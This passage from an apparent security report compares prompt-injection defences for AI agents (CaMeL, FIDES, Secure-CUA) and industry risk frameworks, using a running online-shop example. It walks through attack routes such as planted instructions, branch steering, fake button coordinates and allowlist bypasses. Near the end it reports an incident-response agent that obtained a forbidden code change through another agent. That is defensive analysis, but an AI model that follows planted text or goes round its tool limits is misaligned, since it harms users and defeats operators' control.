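The model writes all four lines before anyone opens the notes. Suppose an outside consultant attended the meeting and can edit the notes.

The consultant first adds an instruction to delete the spreadsheet and forward the user's inbox. The quarantined model reads this and might follow the instruction, but its output becomes the value of "address". The program has no step that deletes a file or forwards an inbox, so neither happens.

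The consultant then tries a simpler attack, replacing the address in the notes with their own. The quarantined model correctly reports the new address and the program runs as written, so the budget goes to the consultant even though no model has made a mistake or followed a planted command.

| Part of the action | Who chose it | Could the consultant change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending one email | The user | No |
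| Which file to attach | The user | No |
| Where to send it | Whoever last edited the notes | Yes, unless a rule stops the email |

CaMeL protects the plan, but the user's request didn't specify the email address, so the agent has to take it from the notes. The remaining defence is the interpreter's record that the address came from a document an outsider can edit. A rule could use that record to block the email, but it would also block emails to a genuine new address in the notes. The interpreter could instead ask the user to confirm the address, but that helps only if the user can recognise the right one.

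A typed field would narrow the consultant's choice. The quarantined model could pick a person from the user's contacts instead of returning an address. The consultant might then still get the file sent to the wrong colleague, but could receive it themselves only if they were already a contact. The user could no longer send files to new people this way.

Plans with branches give outsiders another way to influence what an agent does. If the program sends the file only when the notes record the client's approval, anyone who can edit the notes can decide whether the file goes out. Security researchers call this "branch steering". The outsider can choose only between branches that the privileged model wrote in advance, so an operator can at least inspect the worst one.

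*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that designs like CaMeL also assume tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email. A rule about recipients is easy to apply to that tool, but much harder to apply to an instruction to click at a certain point on a screen.

### Taint tracking in FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, Microsoft's FIDES, chooses each step as it goes, whereas CaMeL writes a whole program first. FIDES attaches an integrity label and a confidentiality label to every piece of data. In a detailed version, the integrity label lists who could have written the data, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. A summary's integrity label includes every possible writer of its sources, as under the least-trusted-contributor rule, but its confidentiality label includes only people who may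 read all the sources. If Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

When part of a tool's result is less trusted than what the planning model has read so far, FIDES stores that part under a name and shows the model the rest. The model might see an email's date, for example, but not its text. It can pass the text to a tool unread, or ask an isolated model a question about it. It can also open the text, but FIDES labels everything the model does afterwards as influenced by an outsider. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call.

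These checks can apply different rules to different parts of an action. For an email, a rule could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source while letting the message contain untrusted text. That rule would reject the consultant's address. A confidentiality rule could also restrict the budget to people entitled to read it, so the consultant wouldn't receive it even if the user typed the address.

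Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their count of successful injections excludes cases they judged AgentDojo had miscounted. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
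| FIDES without rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without the rules, FIDES still allowed 21 injections because the model could open untrusted text and then carry on as normal. The rules stopped these injections but made the system less useful. FIDES recovered some of that usefulness by hiding text.

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same rules. But an operator who starts with an unprotected agent would see a large drop, since the four rates average 84% for the ordinary agent without rules and 50% for FIDES with them. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, FIDES's advantage under the rules grew to 16 points, and its completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old now, so the drop might be smaller with a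 current one.

The zero in the table is more reliable than a zero from a detector because FIDES's rules check labels, and an attacker can't change a label by rewording the text. The researchers used a fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues showed that fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. But to get past FIDES, a more inventive attacker would have to find an action that the rules allow or some data with the wrong label.

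Three attacks on FIDES succeeded by AgentDojo's criteria with the rules on, all in Slack. Across the systems tested, Costa and colleagues excluded some cases, including actions the rules permitted, such as sending a Slack message without a link, and attacks that only altered text. An operator might still count a false message to its staff as a successful attack.

The test's labels were also nearly ideal, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, which covered every attack in the test. The shop has no list of future attacks, so it can't label fields this way. If it forgot that customers can fill in the "delivery instructions" field, FIDES would treat their words as trusted and the rules would let them through. The shop could use markers to look for such fields, as AIOpsShield does for logs.

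### When the plan depends on the text

Some tasks require an agent to decide what to do next based on what it reads. A user might ask it to pay the bill in a certain file, or to do everything due today on a to-do list. Costa and colleagues found that 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks were like this, but only 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking happened because the agent had to open a file to learn what to pay, and the rules then blocked the payment, as intended, even though the user had asked for it.

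Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the ability to follow new instructions is often useful. An agent summarising a bug report may discover that it depends on another report, and decide to summarise both. Even a tool's manual is a set of instructions from somebody else. They suggest that an attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. Agents currently have little reliable information about an instruction's source.

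FIDES offers a compromise in which the outsider's text can determine which of a fixed set of answers the planning model receives. For example, if the user wants meeting requests added to a calendar, the planning model asks an isolated model whether an email contains one, and can receive only yes or no. If yes, an isolated model extracts the date, time and participants, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

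The menu can be longer, like one Costa and colleagues mention that offers scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. An outsider can choose from this list but can't add to it, so every item should be something the operator would let a stranger trigger. Forwarding an email would be safe only if the operator had fixed the destination. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the completion rates don't show how many of the blocked tasks a menu would let the agent complete.

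Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers at organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper's design patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which the researchers consider worthwhile for the added security. The shop would lose little, because it can list nearly everything a support agent should do, but a personal assistant would lose more, since people expect it to handle requests nobody planned for.

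### Secure-CUA: splitting the screen

Computer-use agents look at a screen, then click and type. Choudhary and colleagues give the example of Bob, who runs an online store and asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. An outsider could interfere at two points. The review might contain text claiming that it belongs in the Title field, and the agent might choose that field as a result. Or the agent might correctly choose the Description field, but a misleading advert could make it click on the Title field instead.

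An agent that follows a fixed plan can still click the wrong button. CaMeL-CUA adapts CaMeL to screens, and its program uses a vision model to find each button. Choudhary and colleagues attacked it on a simulated forum, where its task was to upvote a post. They planted a notice that the voting buttons had moved and gave false coordinates for them. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post, even though the program was unchanged and still specified the upvote button. Five runs of one task are too few to give a general success rate, but they show that the weakness exists.

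In October 2026, Choudhary and colleagues proposed Secure-CUA, which keeps untrusted text away from both the choice of action and the search for the button. For every action, it goes through these steps:

1. A browser extension covers each untrusted part of the page, such as a review or an advert, with a numbered box.
2. A model reads the user's request and the covered page, then writes a short program for the next action. The program contains any questions about the covered parts, the type of each answer and how the agent may use it.
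3. An isolated model answers the questions. The program can use a number or a yes directly, but it handles free text without exposing it to the other models.
4. Another model finds the right button or field on the covered page.
5. The software inserts any free text and carries out the action.

Bob's review can therefore supply the words that go into the Description field but can't change which field they go into. Because the agent writes a new program after each action, it can respond to an unexpected page, whereas CaMeL-CUA has to write one program for the whole task in advance.

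Choudhary and colleagues measured usefulness on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They ran each task five times with each of three recent models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent and used 10.3% more tokens.

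The average loss is small, but individual results varied widely. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did 20.4 points better than the unprotected agent on the shop's management pages, perhaps because each model had less to read at once. With Claude Opus 5, it did as much as 13.4 points worse on one site. An older model, GPT-5, wrote CaMeL-CUA's plans in every run, which may have lowered its score.

None of the 6,000 runs included an attack, so Secure-CUA has no measured attack success rate. The case for its security is a mathematical proof. The proof covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which a test can't do, but it assumes that the software works, that the model finds the right button on the covered page, and that the labels mark everything an attacker could control. The model won't always find the right button, even without an attack.

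The labels are the hardest requirement for an operator to meet. The researchers wrote them by hand, with 18 entries for the forum and 123 for the shop's management pages. If the shop redesigned its site and the rule for reviews no longer matched, every review would appear uncovered. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that other researchers' methods could automate the labelling, but those methods could also miss things.

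Secure-CUA controls how the agent uses an answer but does not ensure that the answer is true. Even with perfect labels, supplier C's false fault rate would still go into the purchasing agent's formula.

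## Which controls does each level of reach call for?

The more easily outsiders can write what an agent reads, the less the agent should be able to do before a person or independent software checks the result. Several organisations have published rules for deciding how much freedom an agent can have. Three of the six compared here classify exposure to outsiders only as present or absent, so they treat the online shop's inbox the same as a web page that the shop's agent will probably never open.

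### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three features in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Besides email, external communication includes requesting a web address, loading an image (as in ForcedLeak and EchoLeak) and showing the user a link to click, any of which can leak data. A single tool can supply all three features. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes containing that code.

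Willison had collected dozens of examples of these attacks on commercial products. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data took. But users who connect tools from several vendors can create a new route that no vendor is responsible for, so Willison advised users to avoid the combination themselves.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that sees no private data could still pay a fraudulent refund.

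### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state (for example, edit a record or make a payment) or communicate externally.

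If an agent needs all three properties without starting a new session with an empty context window, Meta says it must not operate autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs "another reliable means of validation".

Meta gives a hypothetical design for each permitted pair. The last column of this table adds risks that remain, and Meta acknowledges that most of them are outside the rule.

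| Pair | Example | What replaces the missing property | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant can't open web addresses it made up | Bad advice, or a user who confirms without reading |
| A and C | Web research assistant | The browser runs in isolation, with no logged-in accounts and little private information | Spam or other harm to third parties |
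| B and C | Internal coding agent | A filter removes text by untrusted authors | Mistakes, insiders and wrongly labelled text |

Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The operator would have to block changes to those systems too, because any planted text would still be in the context window and could include an instruction to delete something.

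Starting a new session removes that text only if nothing else carries it over. An agent with long-term memory could store a stranger's rule in one session and follow it in the next, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments. For such an agent, [A] should count as present until the operator has cleared or checked its memory.

### Can two of the three properties still cause harm?

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) warmly welcomes the rule but objects to that label for the pair [A] and [C]. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data or sensitive systems.

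Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without [B] can therefore write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

The reply answers most of the objection. Suppose the shop's agent read the web and posted on the shop's public social media account. It would have no private data, but a false post could damage the business, so the account is a sensitive system and the agent has all three properties. However, the operator has to decide which systems are sensitive, and two operators could classify the same agent differently. Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the user, but an isolated research agent that floods other people's websites with requests might be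 harmless to its user and a nuisance to everyone else.

Willison nevertheless considers the rule the best practical advice available while nobody has a dependable defence against prompt injection.

### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton describes four questions that Anthropic asks about a proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
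3. What is the blast radius if it is misaligned (meaning that it acts against its operator's intentions)?
4. What can the operator observe, and can it tell the agent's actions from the user's?

The operator then grants only the abilities the task requires. Clinton recommends doing this action by action. If a company fears an agent will delete its production database, it should remove the delete action from the agent's tools and leave the others. An agent that handles someone's email and also reads web search results should by default create drafts for a person to send. This email rule is one of the few places where a framework links a particular source to a particular action.

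The questions allow more detailed answers than a count of properties, but Clinton gives no scale for the first one. He tells operators to proceed quickly if the answer is "nothing", but he doesn't distinguish between an agent that reads one supplier's emails and one that reads the whole web, which both take in untrusted content.

### OpenAI's maximum completed effect

OpenAI defines an agent's maximum completed effect as "the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required". If the support agent writes a refund request and a manager decides whether to pay it, the agent's maximum completed effect on the shop's money is the request. If the agent can pay £50 by itself, the maximum completed effect is a payment of at least £50.

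With a £50 limit on each refund, the shop may still lose much more than £50, because the agent can issue more than one. If the agent can make n payments of up to L pounds before anyone intervenes, it can pay out up to nL pounds. At £50 each, 200 refunds overnight would cost the shop £10,000. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the total.

A check on the final action also doesn't undo the agent's earlier steps. In OpenAI's example of an agent that drafts replies to customers, approval stops a bad email, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and what it sends.

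OpenAI separates controls that software enforces from checks that only advise, such as a second model that flags suspicious requests. If something must never happen automatically, an advisory check shouldn't be the only protection. The enforced control should be as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the shop's payment system should itself reject a £500 refund, however the request reached it.

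The guide also tells operators to identify which low-trust inputs could affect an agent's plan or choice of tools. This produces an unranked list of sources.

### Frameworks that grade autonomy

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* classifies systems by how predictable their steps are.

| Level | How the system works | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to one model | Ordinary security for the model's interface |
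| 1 | Several calls happen in a fixed order | Trace the data by hand and arrange the steps so untrusted data never reaches a sensitive tool |
| 2 | The model chooses between branches at fixed points, with no loops | List every path, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider manual approval of sensitive actions |
| 3 | The model freely chooses its steps and can revise its plan | Track and clean untrusted data, and consider manual approval of sensitive actions |

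The shop's agent is at level 3. An agent that can choose any of five tools at each of ten steps has nearly 10 million possible sequences, so the shop can't inspect each one in advance. Once untrusted text enters the agent's loop, it can influence almost everything that follows. Taint tracking is therefore most useful at level 3, but it is hardest to do there without blocking ordinary work.

NVIDIA stresses that a higher level isn't necessarily riskier. Most of the risk comes from the tools, so a level 3 agent with no sensitive tools may be safer than a level 1 system that feeds strangers' text into a payment tool. Data in this scheme is either trusted or untrusted, and the levels measure how hard it is to follow that data through the system.

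AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also grades autonomy and "agency", which AWS defines as the range of actions a system may take. Its running example is a calendar agent. In scope 1, the agent only finds free times. In scope 2, it sends an invitation after the user approves. In scope 3, it books the meeting without asking again. In scope 4, it starts by itself when another agent reports that people agreed to meet.

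AWS matches each scope to controls such as identity checks and logging. But an agent that reads only staff calendars and one that reads invitations from strangers would both be in scope 1. In the scope 4 example, the agent acts on a meeting summary, so a guest from another company could influence it just by speaking in the meeting. An operator could use the matrix to decide how closely to supervise an agent, but would need another method to find out who can influence it.

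The frameworks compare as follows.

| Framework | Exposure to outsiders | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta (Willison) | Yes or no | Nothing |
| Rule of Two (Meta) | Yes or no, for each session | Nothing |
| Four questions (Clinton) | A list of untrusted sources, with "nothing" as a special case | Blast radius |
| Enterprise guide (OpenAI) | A list of low-trust inputs | The effects an agent can complete |
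| Autonomy levels (NVIDIA) | Yes or no, for each flow of data | Predictability |
| Scoping matrix (AWS) | Not a separate factor | Agency and autonomy |

A yes-or-no rule is quick to apply and hard to argue with, which is useful when a company has hundreds of agents to review. It is also cautious, a useful precaution because an operator can easily underestimate how often an agent will read a stranger's page. But it doesn't show whether the shop should spend its next month securing attachments or web search. The channel scores can help with that decision, since attachments scored 3 and web search scored 1.

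### Is the risk near zero without untrusted input?

Clinton claims that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is near zero. This is reasonable for prompt injection by outsiders, provided the operator has checked that no outsider's text gets in through a log or a ticket, but it is too strong for agents in general.

Employees and ordinary programs make mistakes too, but OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that tries to renew a lapsing subscription suggests that some of the remaining mistakes are specific to agents. An employee would be expected to recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and a conventional program would stop because renewal isn't in its rules. The agent can improvise like a person and act as fast as a program, which can cause trouble even if no outsider has written anything it reads.

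Clinton makes a similar point, writing that an agent that drifts from its operator's intentions is indistinguishable from an insider attack. His other three questions deal with that risk, so an answer of "nothing" to the first question can shorten the review but shouldn't end it.

Suppose a staff-only version of the support agent makes 20,000 refunds a year of £40 each, and adds a zero to one in 5,000 of them. Four customers would get £400 instead of £40, and the shop would lose £1,440. A £50 limit in the payment system would stop all four of these refunds. The shop needs that limit whether or not strangers can write to the agent.

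### How much is human approval worth?

All of these frameworks except the lethal trifecta use human approval, but they differ on how far to rely on it. Meta says approval can make up for having all three dangerous properties. NVIDIA calls it a last resort for level 3 systems when the operator can neither clean nor track untrusted data.

Meta admits that a design can satisfy its rule and still fail if the user is "blindly confirming" a warning. The AI Now Institute made the same objection about developers who tire of approving commands. Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI give no figures for how often people approve something harmful, so the value of human approval is mostly a matter of judgement.

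Reviewers may start approving requests out of habit when harmful ones are rare. If the support agent asks for 200 approvals a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful one appears about every 50 days. By then the reviewer has approved roughly 10,000 harmless requests and has good reason to think reading them is a waste of time.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the reviewer catches 60% of harmful requests, so each one has a 40% chance of approval. An attacker who makes five independent attempts would then succeed at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If the shop permanently blocked the attacker after the first rejection, the chance would stay at 40%. A reviewer is therefore much more useful if a rejected request has consequences for whoever caused it.

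Human approval is also a better safeguard when people have fewer requests to review. The shop's software can check small refunds against the order and leave only unusual ones for a person. Attackers would learn to keep their requests small, but the limits on each refund and on the daily total would still restrict how much they can take.

OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For example, "Send the March budget to an address outside the company?" is a much better question than "Use the email tool?" The reviewer should also see the original order, because the agent's summary may repeat whatever misled the agent. AWS recommends expiring approvals and strong login checks for approvers. These measures make it harder for an attacker to forge or reuse an approval, but they don't show that the approver read the request.

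Asking ordinary users to do this is even harder. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its head of security described a "watch mode" that makes the user keep a sensitive page open while the agent works on it. Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's website, but it didn't seem to switch on for either. He considers it unfair to expect most users to make security decisions for an agent.

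Developers are now replacing some human approval with software. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison notes that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews risky actions. This avoids mistakes caused by human boredom, but classifiers also make mistakes. In an August case that Willison (2026) discusses, the classifier let an agent start a malicious program, then blocked the agent's command when it detected the problem and tried to stop the program. Willison concludes that an agent that might attract an attacker's attention should run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with restricted network access and no valuable passwords.

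### Do outbound limits stop data theft?

Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations an operator's strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic passes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure or avoid, and the proxy blocks any address that isn't on the list. He argues that even if planted text fools the agent, the agent can't send the data anywhere the attacker controls.

ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and the attack on Claude Cowork all got past lists of allowed destinations. Each list worked as written but included a destination that an attacker could use. In ForcedLeak it was an expired domain, in EchoLeak it was a Microsoft service that forwarded requests, and in the Claude Cowork attack it was Anthropic's own file service, where the attacker had an account.

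An operator can tighten its list in response by removing domains nobody uses, avoiding services that forward requests, and allowing uploads only to its own accounts on approved domains. Clinton also recommends keeping login credentials out of the agent's environment and having the proxy add them to outgoing requests. A proxy that accepted only the user's own credentials should have stopped the upload from Cowork, because the attacker had supplied a different key.

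A list of permitted domains is less useful for customer support, where the possible attacker is also the person the agent has to answer. If a customer persuades the agent to reveal somebody else's address, the agent can send it in an ordinary chat reply. The shop has to prevent this by giving the agent only the records of the customer it is talking to. Outbound limits also don't prevent harm inside the permitted systems, such as an improper refund.

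### What public bodies ask for

In early 2026, CAISI asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that concern about these threats is slowing adoption. Most respondents thought that established security practices still apply but need adapting. The document summarises opinions and doesn't set requirements.

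*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that respondents to NIST's request for information most often recommended combining minimal permissions, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, wanted full virtual machines for isolation because containers, a lighter alternative, share the core of the host's operating system. Several respondents warned that standards for logging and monitoring agents are still immature. Some of the companies recommending these controls also sell them, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

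On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends phishing emails instructing an agent that monitors the mailbox to download malware. The agencies want organisations to introduce agents gradually and use them only for low-risk tasks, with strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* also reports a warning against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

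This advice is so cautious that many commercial agents would have trouble meeting it. A support agent that can issue refunds is low-risk only if its limits are tight enough. The guidance gives the shop a good reason to start with small refunds, but no method for deciding how much more to restrict the agent once it reads uploads.

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework starts with what an agent can do, then links its capabilities, components and design to risks and technical controls. Like the AWS matrix, it is organised mainly around the agent rather than the people who can write to it.

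Where it applies, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, so it would cover systems like the CV-scoring model and the welfare agent described earlier. An ordinary shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

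### Four versions of the support agent

The table applies these ideas to the shop's agent as it gains new sources. The settings are a synthesis, not prescribed by any framework. The money limits are only examples, and a real shop would set its own based on its prices and losses. Each version of the agent keeps the controls from the columns to its left unless the table shows a replacement.

| | Price list only | With customer messages | With uploads | With web search |
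|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can influence it | Staff | Also any customer | Also the author of any forwarded file | Also anyone with a website |
| Permitted actions | Quote prices and refund up to the listed price, with a £50 maximum | Look up that customer's orders, reply to them, and refund up to what they paid, with the same maximum | The same, but a model without tools reads files and returns only fixed fields | The same, but a separate model searches and returns only a price and its source |
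| Outbound limits | No outside messages or web requests | Replies only to that customer, with no outside links or images | No network access for software that opens files | Searches containing only a product name from the catalogue, on approved sites |
| Approval points | Refunds over £50, or over £500 in total per day | Also changes to payment or delivery details | Also refunds that depend on an attachment the shop can't verify | Also any web price more than 20% from the last listed price |
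| Logging | Who asked, the price used and the amount | Also messages, tool requests and blocked attempts | Also the original file and the text extracted from it | Also the search, the address and a copy of the page |
| Testing | Typing errors, wrong products and outsiders' text in the price list | Also lies, requests for other people's data, and attacks revised over many messages | Also hidden text, forged receipts and files that won't open | Also fake pages with a marker, with and without genuine pages beside them |

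If the agent reads only the price list, the controls mainly guard against mistakes. The shop should still check that the list is really internal, because if staff paste in suppliers' product descriptions, the suppliers can write to the agent too.

Adding customer messages makes the biggest difference, because anyone can now write to the agent and be fairly sure that it will read every word. The agent also has all three of Meta's properties. The shop could have a person approve every refund, but it validates small ones with software instead. The software can confirm that the order exists, that the customer paid £40 and that the money is going back to the same card, but not that the kettle arrived cracked. Some customers will lie and get £40, just as they do with human staff, and the limits keep that loss small enough to accept.

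The shop logs blocked attempts because they may show that someone is practising an attack. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, what the agent did, where it sent things, any approvals and the final effect, while keeping as little sensitive content as possible. The shop should therefore decide how long to keep customers' messages before it starts storing them. The shop also needs a way to stop the agent and a separate way to cancel its access, since stopping a task doesn't necessarily cancel credentials that another service already holds.

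Customers can send uploads about as easily as messages, so the refund limits don't need to change. The new problems are hidden text and authors the shop has never dealt with. A model without tools can extract an order number and a date for the shop's software to check. A person reviewing a refund should see the extracted text beside the page as it normally looks, so that a white-on-white instruction is visible.

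Web search lets the most people write text that the agent might read, but any one of them is unlikely to reach it. The extra controls guard against a bad page that stays up for months until the right search finds it. The searching model has no customer records and can't issue refunds, so a bad page can affect little beyond the price the model reports. A plausible false price would still get through, and the shop might quote it to a customer.

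The shop should repeat the tests whenever the model or its tools change. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain write access after an update. It also recommends testing tools in combination, because two tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

### Removing an action instead of a source

Suppose the support agent has fewer controls than the table recommends. It reads messages, attachments and web pages, and it can set the amount of a refund, email any address and redirect an order. Any of the three sources could influence any of the three actions, so an outsider has nine possible routes to a harmful result.

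| | Set a refund amount | Email any address | Change a delivery address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
| Attachment | Route 4 | Route 5 | Route 6 |
| Web page | Route 7 | Route 8 | Route 9 |

Blocking web search would remove routes 7 to 9. Removing the ability to email any address would remove routes 2, 5 and 8. Either change would stop the attack described at the start of this report, in which a web page contains instructions for the agent to email a customer's order history to a stranger.

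Removing the action is the better choice for that attack. The shop keeps its web search, and the same instruction also fails when it arrives in a message or a PDF, which an attacker can be much surer the agent will read. The agent loses very little, because it only needs to reply to the customer it is already talking to.

The same reasoning applies to refunds. In the original kettle example, the agent searched the web for a price because the shop no longer stocked that model. If the payment system returns what the customer paid, no web page can raise the refund. The agent can still search for a replacement kettle, but a false price would lead to a bad recommendation rather than an inflated refund.

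Some routes are more dangerous than others, so counting them only shows where to look. Some sources are worth removing no matter what actions the agent can take. For example, if a page's only effect is that customers get false safety advice, the only action left to take away is answering the question.

Removing an action also works only if the agent can't get another system to perform it. Anthropic's incident-response agent had no tool for changing code, but it got a change written by asking another agent over Slack. This case counts against Clinton's argument that an agent will never attempt an action missing from its tool list. Similarly, if the shop takes email away from its support agent but lets it message a second agent that can send email, the support agent may still be able to get emails sent.
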